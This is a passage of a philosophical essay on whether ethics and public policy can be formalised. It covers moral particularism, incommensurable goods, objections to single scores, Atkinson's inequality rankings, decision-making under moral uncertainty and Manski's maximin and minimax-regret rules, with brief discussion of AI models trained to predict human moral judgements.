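The second argument for "never" goes back to Aristotle. In *Happiness as the Goal of Human Life*, the first book of his *Nicomachean Ethics*, he said that an educated person looks for only as much precision as the subject allows. He thought it as foolish to demand proofs from an orator as to accept merely plausible arguments from a mathematician. In ethics, things that are usually good sometimes do harm. Wealth has ruined some people and courage has killed others, so conclusions about how to act are true only for the most part.

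Exceptions to moral and political rules are no great obstacle to formal methods. Weather forecasts are sometimes wrong too, and forecasters use a great deal of mathematics. McCarthy put his hopes in non-monotonic logic because he wanted conclusions that could have exceptions.

The philosopher John McDowell went further in *Virtue and Reason* (1979), arguing that nobody can codify a mature moral outlook. However carefully you wrote down your own views as rules, you would eventually meet a case in which applying them mechanically seemed wrong to you. You might not have changed your mind, since the rules may never have captured what you thought.

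One of McDowell's examples is kindness. A kind person pays attention to other people's feelings, but sparing someone's feelings is sometimes wrong because another person's rights are at stake. To be kind at the right times, you therefore need to be sensitive to fairness as well, and in the end to everything else that matters morally. McDowell also denied that a good person ranks her concerns in advance. When she misses a party to comfort a friend, she does so because she sees her friend's trouble as what matters most that evening, not because she is applying a rule that friends come before parties. On another evening she might rightly go to the party.

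McDowell used an example from Wittgenstein to argue that moral judgement can be rational even if no set of rules captures it. A teacher asks a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil gets to 1000 correctly, then writes 1004 and 1008, and insists that he is going on in the same way. Nothing he wrote earlier rules this out, because any finite list of numbers fits many different rules. Our confidence that most pupils won't do this comes from a shared human sense of what counts as going on in the same way, not from inspecting a rule inside anyone's head. If even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, moral judgement can depend on it too and still be rational.

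The example is a good defence of judgement without rules, but it doesn't show that morality has no rules, since "add 2" is about as easy to codify as anything could be. McDowell's main reason for thinking that morality has none was that this seems obvious to an "unprejudiced eye". His view is plausible, given how often philosophers have found counterexamples to one another's principles. But people who think morality just hasn't been formalised yet would also expect the principles proposed so far to have counterexamples.

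Jonathan Dancy gives a more specific reason in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. Particularists think that sound moral judgement doesn't depend on a supply of principles. Dancy's main claim is that a feature can count in favour of an act in one case, against it in another, and make no difference in a third. For example, the fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it for someone who wants to protest against a law that interferes in private life. Tsu gives another example in *Reason Holism, Individuation and Embeddedness*. The fact that a statement is a lie is usually a reason not to say it, but can be a reason to say it in a game of bluff.

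If Dancy is right, a formula that gives each feature a fixed weight will go wrong. Suppose a lie scores −3 in ordinary life and should score +2 in a game. No single weight fits both cases, but this formula does:

score = −3 × lie + 5 × lie × game

Here "lie" is 1 if the statement is a lie, "game" is 1 if it is made in a game, and each is 0 otherwise. A lie outside a game scores −3, and a lie inside one scores −3 + 5 = 2. So a simple formula can let the same feature count against an act in one context and in favour of it in another. The philosopher Brad Hooker makes the related argument that particularism doesn't follow from Dancy's distinction between reasons and the conditions that enable or disable them, even if the distinction is sound.

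Dancy can rule out the formula only if the exceptions never end, or are at least too many to write down, and that may be so. A lie in a game seems wrong again if your opponent is a small child who hasn't understood the rules, and perhaps all right again if losing a sweet is the quickest way for her to learn them. Twenty features that are each present or absent give more than a million combinations, and any of them could need its own verdict. Nobody could write down that many verdicts, although someone could perhaps learn them.

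### Learning what nobody can write down

McDowell described children learning morality from an adult who tells or shows them what to do in a few cases, with some talk about why. They then cope with new cases without further advice. Dancy compares moral knowledge to knowing the word "and". No single meaning covers "two and two make four", "the smoke rose higher and higher" and "And what do you think you are doing?", but competent speakers have no trouble with any of them. Language models also learned from examples to use "and" correctly in all these ways, so Dancy's comparison counts against the view that computers can't handle what nobody can codify.

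The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer has suggested doing the same for moral judgement. In *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, Conitzer (2024) starts from the objectors' concern that moral reasoning, unlike logic, probability and game theory, has no precise framework that people accept. He thinks it unlikely to get one soon. Simple frameworks can go badly wrong. Crude utilitarianism, for example, might have a surgeon kill a patient with a minor illness and give his organs to several people who would otherwise die. Conitzer thinks the most promising approach for now is for AI systems to learn from human decisions, using either a carefully chosen set of judgements about one subject or a very broad range of data.

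One of his examples is kidney exchange, in which patients whose willing donors don't match them swap donors. There are far too many possible combinations of swaps for a committee to look through, so a computer has to search them. But someone has to decide what the computer should look for, including whether a patient's age or having children should count.

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, a team that includes Conitzer, built models of how individual people choose which of two patients should get a kidney. Each model works in two steps:

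1. It simplifies each fact about the patients in the way that the person seems to. Some people care only whether a patient has any dependants, for example, so the model treats one child and four children alike.
2. It combines the simplified facts and predicts the choice. One standard method, the Bradley–Terry rule, gives each patient a score and divides it by the total. If one patient scores 3 and the other 1, the model gives a 3 in 4 chance that the person will choose the first.

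The researchers used people's past choices to work out which simplifications each person makes. The resulting models predicted kidney decisions at least as accurately as earlier models, with the added advantage that people can read the rules. At least for this narrow task, a formal model can capture much of what people do when they make moral judgements.

McDowell could reply that the task leaves out the hardest part. The researchers decided in advance which facts about the patients to show, whereas he thought that moral judgement consists largely in noticing which facts matter. He could also use the example of the pupil who wrote 1004 again. A model's judgements might match ours for thousands of ordinary patients and then differ wildly for an unusual one. Our shared human nature gives us reason to expect that other people will go on as we would, but we have much less reason to expect this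 of a machine, so we have to keep testing it.

A model that predicted our moral judgements perfectly would not show that they are right, just as the ancient consensus on slavery did not show that slavery was right. People also sometimes change their judgements. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney. Four of them changed their opinions during the conversation, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgements. A model trained on someone's first answers and another trained on her last could both predict those answers perfectly, yet select different patients. To choose between the models, we would have to decide which of her judgements was better, and we can't do that from a record of her choices alone.

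The people in the interviews also disagreed with one another about which facts mattered and how much, so a hospital would have to merge their views into one policy. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that merging people's views only shifts the moral question to whose judgements count, how to collect them and how to combine them, and that this shift is often hidden. One of their examples is whether a website should remove the photograph known as "Napalm Girl", which shows a naked child and documents the horrors of war. The child, Phan Thi Kim Phúc, is now an adult, and a website that let its users vote would first have to decide whether her view should count for more than a stranger's.

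### Goods with no common scale

The third argument is against the scores themselves. If every outcome has a score, for any two outcomes either one score is higher or the two are equal. Some philosophers think that certain pairs of goods are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Joseph Raz defended this view in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), using what philosophers now call the small-improvement argument.

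Suppose Ann could become a lawyer or a clarinettist and, after thinking hard about both careers, judges that neither would be better for her. If they were equally good, any small improvement to one would make it the better choice. But when the law firm offers her another £500 a year, she still doesn't think that the legal career is better than the clarinet. Therefore the two careers were not equally good.

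In symbols, let L be the score of the legal career, C the score of the clarinet and L⁺ the score of the legal career with the extra £500. Ann makes three judgements:

- Neither L nor C is higher than the other.
- L⁺ is higher than L.
- L⁺ is not higher than C.

If each option is given a numerical score, the first judgement means that L = C. Together with the second, this makes L⁺ higher than C, which contradicts the third, so no set of scores fits all three judgements.

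The same thing can happen with policies. Suppose a council can afford either a concert hall or a hospice, and its members think neither is better. Hardly anyone would think a £1,000 cut in the price of the concert hall settled the question, but many of them might if the price were halved. So incommensurable goods can sometimes be compared, because a large enough difference can still decide the matter.

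An obvious reply is that Ann doesn't know which career is better. Perhaps one is better by 20 points on some true scale, but she can't tell which. If £500 a year is worth only one point, she would be sensible not to let it decide. Her judgements would then reflect her ignorance, and the true scores could still exist.

Ruth Chang tried to rebut this reply in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) with an example about taste. If you taste a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, you may find that neither tastes better to you, and that a slightly more fragrant cup of tea still wouldn't taste better than the coffee. It is hard to believe that you are ignorant of some hidden fact about which drink you find tastier. Chang calls such things "on a par", which she regards as a fourth way for two goods to compare, besides better, worse and equal. The philosopher John Broome suggests instead that it is vague which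 is better, much as it can be vague whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

This dispute makes little difference to a government, since on either view no single set of scores is correct. But it matters for von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, which needed one exact chance of getting tea rather than milk at which Ann found the gamble as good as a guaranteed coffee. If some gambles are on a par with the coffee, she might have no definite preference when the chance of tea is anywhere between 50% and 70%. The method would then give the coffee a range from 0.5 to 0.7 instead of a single score.

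People who give up single scores can end up worse off through a series of swaps that each seem acceptable. Suppose Ann accepts the better-paid legal job, then swaps it for the clarinet, which is no worse, and later swaps the clarinet for the legal job at the original salary, which is no worse than the clarinet. She has lost £500 a year. She can protect herself by remembering what she has already turned down, though a government may find that harder because its ministers change. Still, the risk doesn't prove that the true scores exist. Nor do formal methods need complete rankings, since a partial ranking can leave pairs like the legal job and the clarinet unordered.

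### The case against a single number

Isabel Kloumann and Mark Tygert give several other arguments against single scores in their memo *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective* (2020). They were thinking mainly of algorithms that make decisions about people, and they argue that optimising a scalar (a single number) can't be enough to make such algorithms fair.

Kloumann and Tygert's most persuasive example is medicine. A doctor orders many tests and tries to bring the results into a normal range, which varies from patient to patient, rather than reducing a patient's health to one number, like a credit score, and maximising it. Blood pressure might usually matter more than triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, and for a diabetic insulin might matter more than either. But if the diabetic is also at high risk of a stroke, blood pressure may come first again. They think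 nobody could adjust a single score to allow for every such case.

They also point out that someone who compares universities by several criteria can end up going round in a circle. With invented criteria, suppose a student ranks three universities as follows:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Princeton | Stanford | Yale |
| Cost | Stanford | Yale | Princeton |
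| Location | Yale | Princeton | Stanford |

Suppose Princeton beats Stanford on two of a student's three criteria, Stanford beats Yale on two, and Yale beats Princeton on two. If she prefers whichever university wins on more criteria, no set of scores can match her preferences, because Princeton would have to score higher than Stanford, Stanford higher than Yale, and Yale higher than Princeton. But she could avoid this cycle by deciding how much each criterion matters to her, so the example may only show that counting criteria is a poor way to choose.

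Another of their examples comes from the economist Maurice Allais. You can have $1 billion for certain, or a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 billion, a 10% chance of $2 billion and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people take the certain billion. You can then choose between an 11% chance of $1 billion and a 10% chance of $2 billion, and most people choose the chance of $2 billion. Let the value of getting nothing be 0, of $1 billion be a and of $2 billion be b. The first choice implies that 0.11a is greater than 0.10b, while the second implies that it is smaller. So people who make both choices are not maximising the average value of anything.

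This is good evidence about how people choose. But Kloumann and Tygert acknowledge that the memo is mostly about how people behave, while the formula is about what a government should do. A government could accept that its citizens contradict themselves and still try to be consistent in its own policies. We would need a further argument to show that it should copy its citizens.

A government that maximises total well-being may make one person worse off for the sake of the total. A similar problem arises in statistics when you estimate three quantities from noisy measurements and judge the estimates by their total squared error. Willard James and Charles Stein proved in 1961 that you can reduce this total on average by letting each estimate depend on all three measurements, even though the quantities are unrelated. Kloumann and Tygert find this bizarre and blame the use of a single total.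 The total error falls on average, but the estimate of a particular quantity can get worse.

They admit that, in a sense, a single score can always describe what people do, since after the event you could give 1 to whatever happened and 0 to everything else. They set such scores aside because nobody could use them to make a decision. They claim only that no useful score could take account of everything that matters. This is similar to McDowell's claim about rules, and part of the reply is the same, since a computer might learn a score that nobody could write down.

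Kloumann and Tygert would rather rely on prohibitions, with trusted judges to settle conflicts case by case. This has advantages, since people can often agree that something is intolerable without agreeing on what would be ideal. But legislators who limit pollution still have to decide how strict to make the limit. A slightly stricter one would usually cost more and save more lives, so they have to weigh lives against money whether or not they write down a formula.

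### How much each argument rules out

Even if all three arguments succeed, they rule out different things:

| Argument | What it rules out | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Some goods are incommensurable | A complete ranking, and so a single score for every outcome | A partial ranking |
| Nobody can codify moral judgement | A short list of principles that anyone could apply mechanically | A model that learns from examples |
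| Social problems are wicked | A final statement of the problem | A provisional statement that people can revise |

None of them rules out formal treatment altogether. An argument that did would have to show that even partial, provisional models are useless, and Gaertner's comparison of voting rules is a counterexample.

The arguments would most weaken McCarthy's hope that politics could one day be as objective as engineering. A partial ranking is most likely to give an answer when one policy is clearly better, which people may see without a formula, and least likely to when each policy has a different kind of advantage, as with the concert hall and the hospice. People often argue most about choices of the second kind.

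## The view that formal methods work without a settled theory

Defenders of formal methods argue that almost every policy gives up some of one good to get more of another, so a government that refuses to say how much each good counts will still act as though it had decided. A council that can afford a concert hall or a hospice but not both, for example, has to do something with the money, even if nobody can rank the two. On this view, a government can only choose whether to state its weights, and people can check them only if it does.

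### The weights that governments already use

Suppose a safety agency adopts a rule that costs industry $30 million a year and prevents ten deaths. It acts as though preventing a death is worth at least $3 million. If it then rejects a rule that would cost $5 million per death prevented, it acts as though preventing a death is worth less than $5 million. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, found in *Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life* (1988) that some agencies put an explicit value on life and others refused to, but even those that refused revealed a value through the cost of their rules. The agencies differed widely. Nemetz calls the question of whether we should put a money value on life "basically irrelevant", because every public project carries some risk to life and so implies a value.

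*Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) compared the costs of 587 ways of saving lives. The median medical measure cost $19,000 per year of life saved, and the median measure for controlling toxins cost $2.8 million. For the price of one year of life saved by controlling toxins, a government could apparently save about 147 years through medicine. Anyone who thinks a year of life counts the same in both cases has reason to suspect that the money is in the wrong place, even without knowing what a year of life is worth in dollars.

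The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling, in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions*, objects that Tengs's research rests on controversial moral judgements about whose life is worth saving. For example, counting years of life makes saving one child with 70 years left equal to saving seven pensioners with ten years left each. She also criticises Tengs's co-author John Graham for encouraging people to read the figures as proof that federal regulations kill 60,000 Americans a year, which Graham called "statistical murder".

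A deeper problem with the talk of implicit weights is that an official may not be using a price at all. He may ban a poison because he thinks a factory has no right to poison its neighbours. The figure of $2.8 million is then what his policy costs, not his reason for choosing it. He could also think that society owes more protection to people who never agreed to a risk than to patients who can weigh up a treatment for themselves. Still, money spent on the ban can't also go to a hospital, and he ought to be able to say why the ban is worth it. So I think the argument shows that officials should give reasons for their choices, but it doesn't prove that everyone is secretly using a formula.

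Stating a weight can also show how little precision a decision needs. GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities, publishes the moral weights it uses. It estimates that preventing the death of a child under five with malaria nets costs about $7,000, which is 5.8 times the roughly $1,200 it costs to double a person's consumption for a year. A donor who thinks a child's life is worth more than six such doublings should buy nets, and doesn't need to know whether the right figure is 20 or 200.

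Formal methods let people check arguments as well as weights. Parfit argued that anyone who values equality for its own sake must see something good in making the better-off worse off, even if nobody gains, and that prioritarians avoid this objection. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome tests the claim by writing out the formulas, which he can do without first settling which theory is right. If three people have a well-being of 16, 4 and 4, and the first is cut to 4, a prioritarian who adds square roots sees the score fall from 8 to 6. Someone who instead multiplies the numbers in pairs and adds the three products sees it fall from 144 to 48. She also favours equality, but she isn't a prioritarian, because whether she thinks a gain to one person outweighs a loss to another can depend on how well off the third is. No term rises in either formula, so Broome concludes that the objection gives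 prioritarians no advantage.

The economist Tyler Cowen describes a modest version of the view, in which cost-benefit analysis measures a project's efficiency and efficiency is only one consideration among many. An official can then see how much efficiency she would give up for another goal. This is hard to object to, but she still has to decide how much weight to give efficiency. If she states her weight, it can be compared with other people's weights and with her own past choices. Those comparisons can expose an inconsistency, but they can't show that a consistent weight is the right one. An official with good judgement and no formula might do better than a colleague who applies a bad weight consistently.

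### Rankings with gaps

One way to rely less on disputed weights is to rank options only where the ranking doesn't depend on them. The economist Amartya Sen has long argued that this is often enough. He calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no other option is better. Suppose the council could also build a second concert hall that is smaller, uglier and more expensive than the first. The second hall isn't maximal, because the first is better. If the first hall and the hospice are incommensurable, both are maximal but neither is optimal. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen argues that people can properly stop reasoning once they have found a maximal option. They may have to stop anyway, because a choice may be due before the judging is complete, as Sen pointed out in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997).

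A partial ranking is only useful if it orders many pairs. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990), in *Inequality and Welfare in Market Economies*, describe the usual way to build one, which is to list every social welfare function you regard as admissible and keep only the rankings on which they all agree. If you admit every function that goes up when anyone's well-being does, you are left with the Pareto test, but you can rank more pairs by admitting fewer functions.

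The British economist Tony Atkinson proved the best-known result of this kind in 1970. Aaberge, Bourguignon and colleagues (2017), in *Tony Atkinson and His Legacy*, note that Serge-Christophe Kolm had published similar ideas a year earlier. Consider three ways of dividing a total income of 100 among three people:

| Distribution | Incomes | Poorest person has | Poorest two have | All three have |
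|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 30, 50 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| B | 10, 35, 55 | 10 | 45 | 100 |
| C | 15, 40, 45 | 15 | 55 | 100 |

The last three columns are running totals from the poorest person upwards. Economists plot them, as shares of the whole, on a graph called a Lorenz curve. Atkinson considered functions of this form:

W = u(y₁) + u(y₂) + u(y₃)

Here y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the three incomes. The function is additive because it is a sum, and symmetric because the same curve u applies to everyone, so it doesn't matter who has which income. The curve is increasing, so more income is better, and concave, so it flattens as income rises. Atkinson's theorem is that if one distribution's running totals are never lower than another's, and are higher somewhere, then every function of this kind with a strictly concave curve gives the first distribution a higher score. A's running totals are never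 lower than B's, so A scores higher than B.

B can be turned into A by taking 5 from the person with 55 and 5 from the person with 35, and giving both amounts to the person with 10, which leaves 20, 30 and 50. Each transfer goes from a richer person to a poorer one, and on a curve that flattens, the poorer person gains more than the richer one loses. So a utilitarian who thinks extra money does less good to the rich and a prioritarian who wants extra weight for the poor will both choose A without needing to settle their dispute.

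They may have to settle it before choosing between A and C. The poorest person has more in A (20 rather than 15), but the poorest two together have more in C, so the Lorenz curves cross. Someone who looks only at the poorest person picks A. Someone else might think that 40 is enough for a decent life and that income above that does no good. She adds up the incomes, counting each only up to 40, and picks C because its total is 15 + 40 + 40 = 95, while A's is 20 + 30 + 40 = 90.

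We could settle the matter by also assuming, as Kolm proposed in 1976, that a transfer across a given income gap does more good when both people are poorer. To get from C to A, you could move 5 from the person with 40 to the person with 15, and then move 5 from the same giver, who now has 35, to the person with 45. The first transfer reduces inequality and the second increases it, but the first is between poorer people and crosses a wider gap, so anyone who accepts Kolm's principle must choose A. The woman who counts income only up to 40 will reject the principle, because on her view moving money between two people who are both well below 40 does no good. Each extra assumption ranks more pairs of distributions, but fewer people accept the resulting ranking.

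A policy can change total income as well as how it is divided. Bellù and Liberati (2005), in *Social Welfare Analysis of Income Distributions*, a training guide for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, consider five people with incomes of 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15. A farming policy raises the middle income from 9 to 11 and leaves the others alone. The share of the poorest two falls from 20% to 19.1% and the share of the poorest three rises from 40% to 42.6%, so the Lorenz curves cross and Atkinson's theorem can't rank the two distributions, although nobody has lost anything. Anthony Shorrocks solved this in 1983 by comparing running totals of money instead of shares. These are 3, 9, 20, 32 and 47 with the policy and 3, 9, 18, 30 and 45 without it, so the policy ranks higher. His test also rejects a policy that takes 2 from the richest person and destroys it, even though that makes the shares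 more equal.

The same approach helps with the poverty line. Atkinson (1987) accepted that people would keep disagreeing about where to draw it, and suggested that we may only be able to make comparisons. With any line up to 30, A has no more poor people than B, but with a line of 32, A has two and B has one. Officials who can't agree on a line but all want it below 30 can still agree that poverty is no worse in A.

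Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, similarly argued that one person's welfare can be partly compared with another's, whereas economists had tended to treat such comparisons as either fully possible or impossible. The project that gains Ann £100 and costs Ben £60 does more good than harm if a pound matters less than 1.67 times as much to Ben as to Ann. If everyone agrees that the true figure is between 0.5 and 1.5, the project passes, and nobody needs to give an exact figure. If some people think it could be 2.46, as the British weights imply when Ben's group has half the income of Ann's, it remains undecided whether the project does more good than harm.

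This method has limits even when the curves don't cross. Foster and colleagues construct an economy in which a rich person gives goods to two poorer people, making incomes more equal but leaving one of the two worse off. The poorer people spend all of any extra money on one good, while the rich person spends only half on it, so the gift raises that good's price. The poorest person, who received very little of the gift, can now buy about 11.6 units instead of 12. The three people's well-being goes from 600, 600 and 610 to about 593, 601 and 608, which is worse on every welfare function that Foster and colleagues allow. A ranking of incomes is therefore a reliable guide to welfare only if prices don't change or someone corrects for the change.

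Some people would also reject the theorem's conditions. A libertarian may want to know whether the person with 50 earned it, but symmetry rules that question out. Someone who uses a wheelchair may need 30 to live as well as others do on 20, so the same curve shouldn't apply to everyone. Even people who accept the conditions are only guaranteed to agree when the Lorenz curves don't cross, and in practice they often do.

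### Acting on several moral theories at once

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) ask what a government should do if its members don't know which moral theory is right. They imagine ministers who know exactly what a carbon tax would do. It would make people today worse off and, on balance, make people in the future better off. The ministers still can't tell whether to adopt it, because they don't know how to weigh future people against present ones. They have to act now, and nobody is likely to resolve that question soon.

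MacAskill and colleagues recommend, as a default, treating moral theories much as we treat forecasts. Under each theory, each option has a score for how strong the reasons are for choosing it, called its choiceworthiness. The ministers have a degree of confidence, or credence, in each theory. For each option, they multiply each theory's score by their credence in that theory and add up the results. They then choose the option with the highest total.

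Suppose the ministers have a credence of 0.6 in a theory that favours present people, and 0.4 in one that gives future people full weight. The first theory gives 10 points to policy X, which is to have no tax, and none to policy Y, the tax. The second gives 10k points to Y and none to X, where k says how much a point on the second theory's scale is worth on the first's. The totals are:

- X: 0.6 × 10 = 6
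- Y: 0.4 × 10k = 4k

So X wins only if k is below 1.5. Neither theory fixes k, because doubling every score in the second theory would leave its recommendations unchanged, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which of two days is warmer. Von Neumann and Morgenstern faced the same problem when they could measure Ann's liking for tea but could not compare it with Ben's.

MacAskill and colleagues know this and recommend different methods for different cases. If the theories have scores but no common unit, one method is to rescale each theory's scores to the same spread and then take the average. With only X and Y to choose from, k becomes 1 and X wins by 6 to 4. But the spread depends on which options someone counts. Suppose someone adds a policy Z, closing every factory tomorrow, which scores −90 on the first theory and the same as the tax on the second. The first theory's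 scores are now far more spread out, so rescaling shrinks them. In effect k rises to about 9.5 and the tax wins, even though nobody was going to close the factories. Counting every conceivable policy would prevent this kind of manipulation, but somebody would have to list them all and decide how much each one counts.

Other philosophers would avoid exchange rates. The simplest alternative is to follow the theory in which you have most confidence, which here means X. This ignores how much is at stake and depends on how you count theories. If the ministers notice that their favourite comes in two versions and give each a credence of 0.3, the other theory becomes the favourite at 0.4 and they have to adopt the tax, although they have learned nothing new about it. If the theories only rank the options, without scores, the ministers could treat them as voters with unequal numbers of votes. They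 would then need a voting rule, and would have to choose among Gaertner's nine.

A third alternative is bargaining. Imagine a negotiator for each theory, with bargaining power in proportion to the credence in it, and ask what the negotiators would agree on. One standard rule is to take each side's gain over what it would get if the talks failed, raise it to the power of its credence, and choose the deal with the highest product. Suppose X and Y are now two uses of a budget that the ministers can split, with a share s going to X, and that both sides get nothing if the talks fail. They would choose s to maximise:

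(10s)^0.6 × (10k(1 − s))^0.4

The answer is s = 0.6 whatever k is, because k multiplies every possible deal's product by the same amount. This is a real advantage, since the ministers don't have to agree on k. But they must agree on what counts as failure, because that can change the answer. Suppose that if the talks fail, present spending continues, and the first theory gives this 4 points and the second gives it none. The first negotiator then has less to lose from a breakdown, and the agreed share for X rises to 0.76.

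The default method has two further difficulties. First, a theory that almost nobody believes can determine the decision if it has enough points at stake. With a credence of 0.01 and k = 1,000, the second theory would contribute 100 points to the tax, compared with 9.9 for the alternative. Second, a government has no credences of its own. Ministers could use their own, the public's, or philosophers' answers to the PhilPapers survey. But the share of philosophers who accept a theory isn't the probability that it is true, and choosing whom to ask is a political decision.

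The method works best when these disputes don't affect the decision. If every theory that the ministers take seriously favours the same policy, they can adopt it whatever k is. If they disagree about k but all think it is below 1, they can still agree on X. The disputes probably matter for a carbon tax but not for a cheap children's vaccine.

### Choosing when the facts are uncertain

So far we have assumed that everyone knows what each policy would do. Charles Manski, an American economist, has spent decades studying how to choose policies without that knowledge. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) complains that economists routinely make exact predictions from assumptions they can't defend, a habit he calls "incredible certitude". He would rather work out the range of answers that the data and believable assumptions support, and then consider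 the whole range when choosing a policy.

Suppose a government surveys 1,000 people who took a training scheme. Of the 800 who reply, 400 have jobs. If we assume nothing about the other 200, between 40% and 60% of the trainees have jobs. A bigger survey won't narrow this range if a fifth of the people still don't reply. Researchers can get an exact answer, 50%, by assuming that the people who didn't reply are like those who did. But that assumption could be wrong, because some people may have been too busy working to fill in the form. Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" is that the stronger your assumptions are, the less believable your conclusions become. Much the same happened with the income rankings, where stronger assumptions made it possible to rank more pairs, but fewer people accepted those assumptions.

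Mild assumptions can sometimes narrow the range of possible answers a lot. In one of Manski's examples, data on three doctors' patients show that the chance of survival is between 40% and 70% for the first doctor's patients, between 20% and 60% for the second's, and between 50% and 100% for the third's. If we assume the three groups of patients are alike, the true figure must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%.

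Once officials have a range, they need a rule for choosing. Another of Manski's examples is the choice between two ways to treat a patient at risk of an illness. The numbers here are invented. Treatment P is aggressive and is worth 10 points if it works and 0 if it doesn't. Treatment Q, monitoring the patient, is worth 4 points either way.

| Treatment | If P works | If P fails | Worst result | Largest regret |
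|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Q | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

If the doctors can put a probability on P working, they can choose the treatment with the higher average result, which is P if the probability is above 40%. Manski is more interested in cases where they have no good basis for a probability. A doctor who uses the maximin rule picks the treatment whose worst result is better, which is Q. A doctor who uses minimax regret looks at how far each treatment could fall short of the best available. Q falls short by 6 points if P works, and P falls short by 4 if P fails. She picks P because its largest possible shortfall is smaller.

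The two doctors agree about the evidence and about the value of each result. Maximin looks too cautious in some cases. If P were worth 1,000 points when it worked and 3.9 when it failed, the first doctor would still choose Q. Minimax regret is odd in a different way, because adding a treatment that the doctor won't use can change her choice between the others. Suppose a third treatment, R, is worth 0 if P works and 9 if P fails. The largest regrets are then 9 for P, 6 for Q and 10 for R, so the second doctor switches from P to Q.

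Manski adds that a planner who can divide the patients between the treatments needn't choose only one. To minimise the largest regret, she would give P to a share of them equal to:

6 ÷ (6 + 4) = 60%

Her largest regret is then 2.4 points per patient, compared with 4 if everyone gets P or 6 if everyone gets Q. She would also learn which treatment is better. Some patients might reasonably object that they got a different treatment from the person in the next bed, who has the same condition. A government also can't divide up some decisions in this way, such as whether to build a dam.

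Regret also exposes a value judgement in medical trials. By convention, researchers design a trial so that a new treatment that is no better than the old one has a 5% chance of passing, while a better one has a 10% to 20% chance of failing. Manski and Aleksey Tetenov pointed out in 2016 that the theory behind these tests doesn't justify those figures or include how much patients lose from each mistake. Suppose patients lose 10 points on average when a trial rejects a good treatment, and 1 point when it accepts a bad one. With a 20% chance of the first mistake and a 5% chance of the second, the expected losses are 2 points and 0.05 points. Few people who cared only about the patients would choose to guard so much more carefully against the smaller loss. This is a good reason to state the weights, since doctors had used unstated ones for decades, thinking they were a matter of statistics.

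Manski and two colleagues have also applied minimax regret to climate policy. Several dozen groups around the world run climate models, and nobody has shown which model is best. Researchers usually combine the models' forecasts into one. Manski's team instead treated each credible model as possibly right and looked for the policy whose largest regret across the models was smallest, counting both the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming.

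He acknowledges that when no policy is at least as good as the others in every possible case, officials can call their choice reasonable but not optimal. They could call it optimal if they accepted one model and rejected the rest, but he thinks that claim would be fragile. The method also covers only possibilities that somebody has thought of.

Manski thinks the approach separates two jobs cleanly, because society chooses the welfare function and researchers list what might be true. The separation seems less clean in practice. He has observed elsewhere that researchers usually choose the welfare function themselves, partly by guessing at society's values and partly because some functions are easier to work with. The choice between maximin and minimax regret is a decision about how much risk to take with other people's health, and it belongs to neither job as he describes them.

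### What people still have to decide

These methods weaken the objection's second premise. Perhaps no settled theory supplies a complete ranking of outcomes or an exact model of what policies do, but a government can often choose a policy without either.

However, the disputed choices return in another form. Someone has to decide which welfare functions are admissible, what k is or what happens if the talks fail, and whether to choose by the worst result or the largest regret. Coming late in a calculation does not make these choices technical. For example, a minister who sets k at 2 decides in favour of the carbon tax, as she would if she concluded that future people matter more than she used to think.

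Formal methods make disagreements more precise. Ann and Ben's project depends on whether a pound matters at least 1.67 times as much to Ben, and the carbon tax depends on whether k is above 1.5. For a doctor willing to use probabilities, the aggressive treatment depends on whether it has at least a 40% chance of working. Two people who would never agree on an exact figure may find that they are on the same side of the threshold, and then they can stop arguing. If they are on opposite sides, they at least know what they disagree about. But a person who thinks nobody should trade lives against money at all will not feel that the threshold captures her view.

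Formal methods can't settle which decision rule to use either. We could assign credences to maximin and minimax regret and average their evaluations of each option, but we would need a way to put those evaluations on a common scale and a reason for averaging them. At some point somebody has to choose a number or a rule without a further formula to justify it, and an economist has no better claim than anyone else to make that choice.

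## The view that the goals must be left to politics

Many political theorists think the people who will live with the results should choose how much weight each goal gets. On this view, the members of a society decide its goals, and experts can't discover the goals for them. Nor would even a complete and correct moral theory entitle anyone to impose goals on a society and optimise for them.

*No Room for Political Philosophy* defends the opposite view. It argues that ethics tells us what to aim for and social science tells us what we can do, so the best policy is the solution to a constrained optimisation problem. An adviser to a benevolent monarch could stop work once she had calculated it. The author accepts that people can reasonably disagree about how to compare one person's well-being with another's, and even more about what policies cause, but doesn't count these as philosophical disagreements.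 When a reader asked why a society couldn't aim for something other than the equally weighted sum of individual well-being, the author replied that the equal weights were open to debate, but that the claim that value comes only from conscious beings was "too fundamental to be discussed". A voter who wants her country to preserve its wilderness for its own sake is unlikely to accept that as a reason to stop discussing it.

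### Reasons that the losers could accept

In *Moral Epistemology*, Nagel asks what could justify a policy to a public whose members hold different values. Most of us can't check a toxicologist's estimate of how many cancers a pesticide will cause, so we have to decide which toxicologists to trust. But we can judge for ourselves whether cheaper food is worth the cancers. Nagel admits that some people are better at moral reasoning than others, but he thinks moral judgement is everyone's job. He also thinks that people who make moral judgements for the public should give reasons that the public could come to find persuasive. An official who says only that an expert or a computer has worked out the answer hasn't given such reasons, even if the answer is right.

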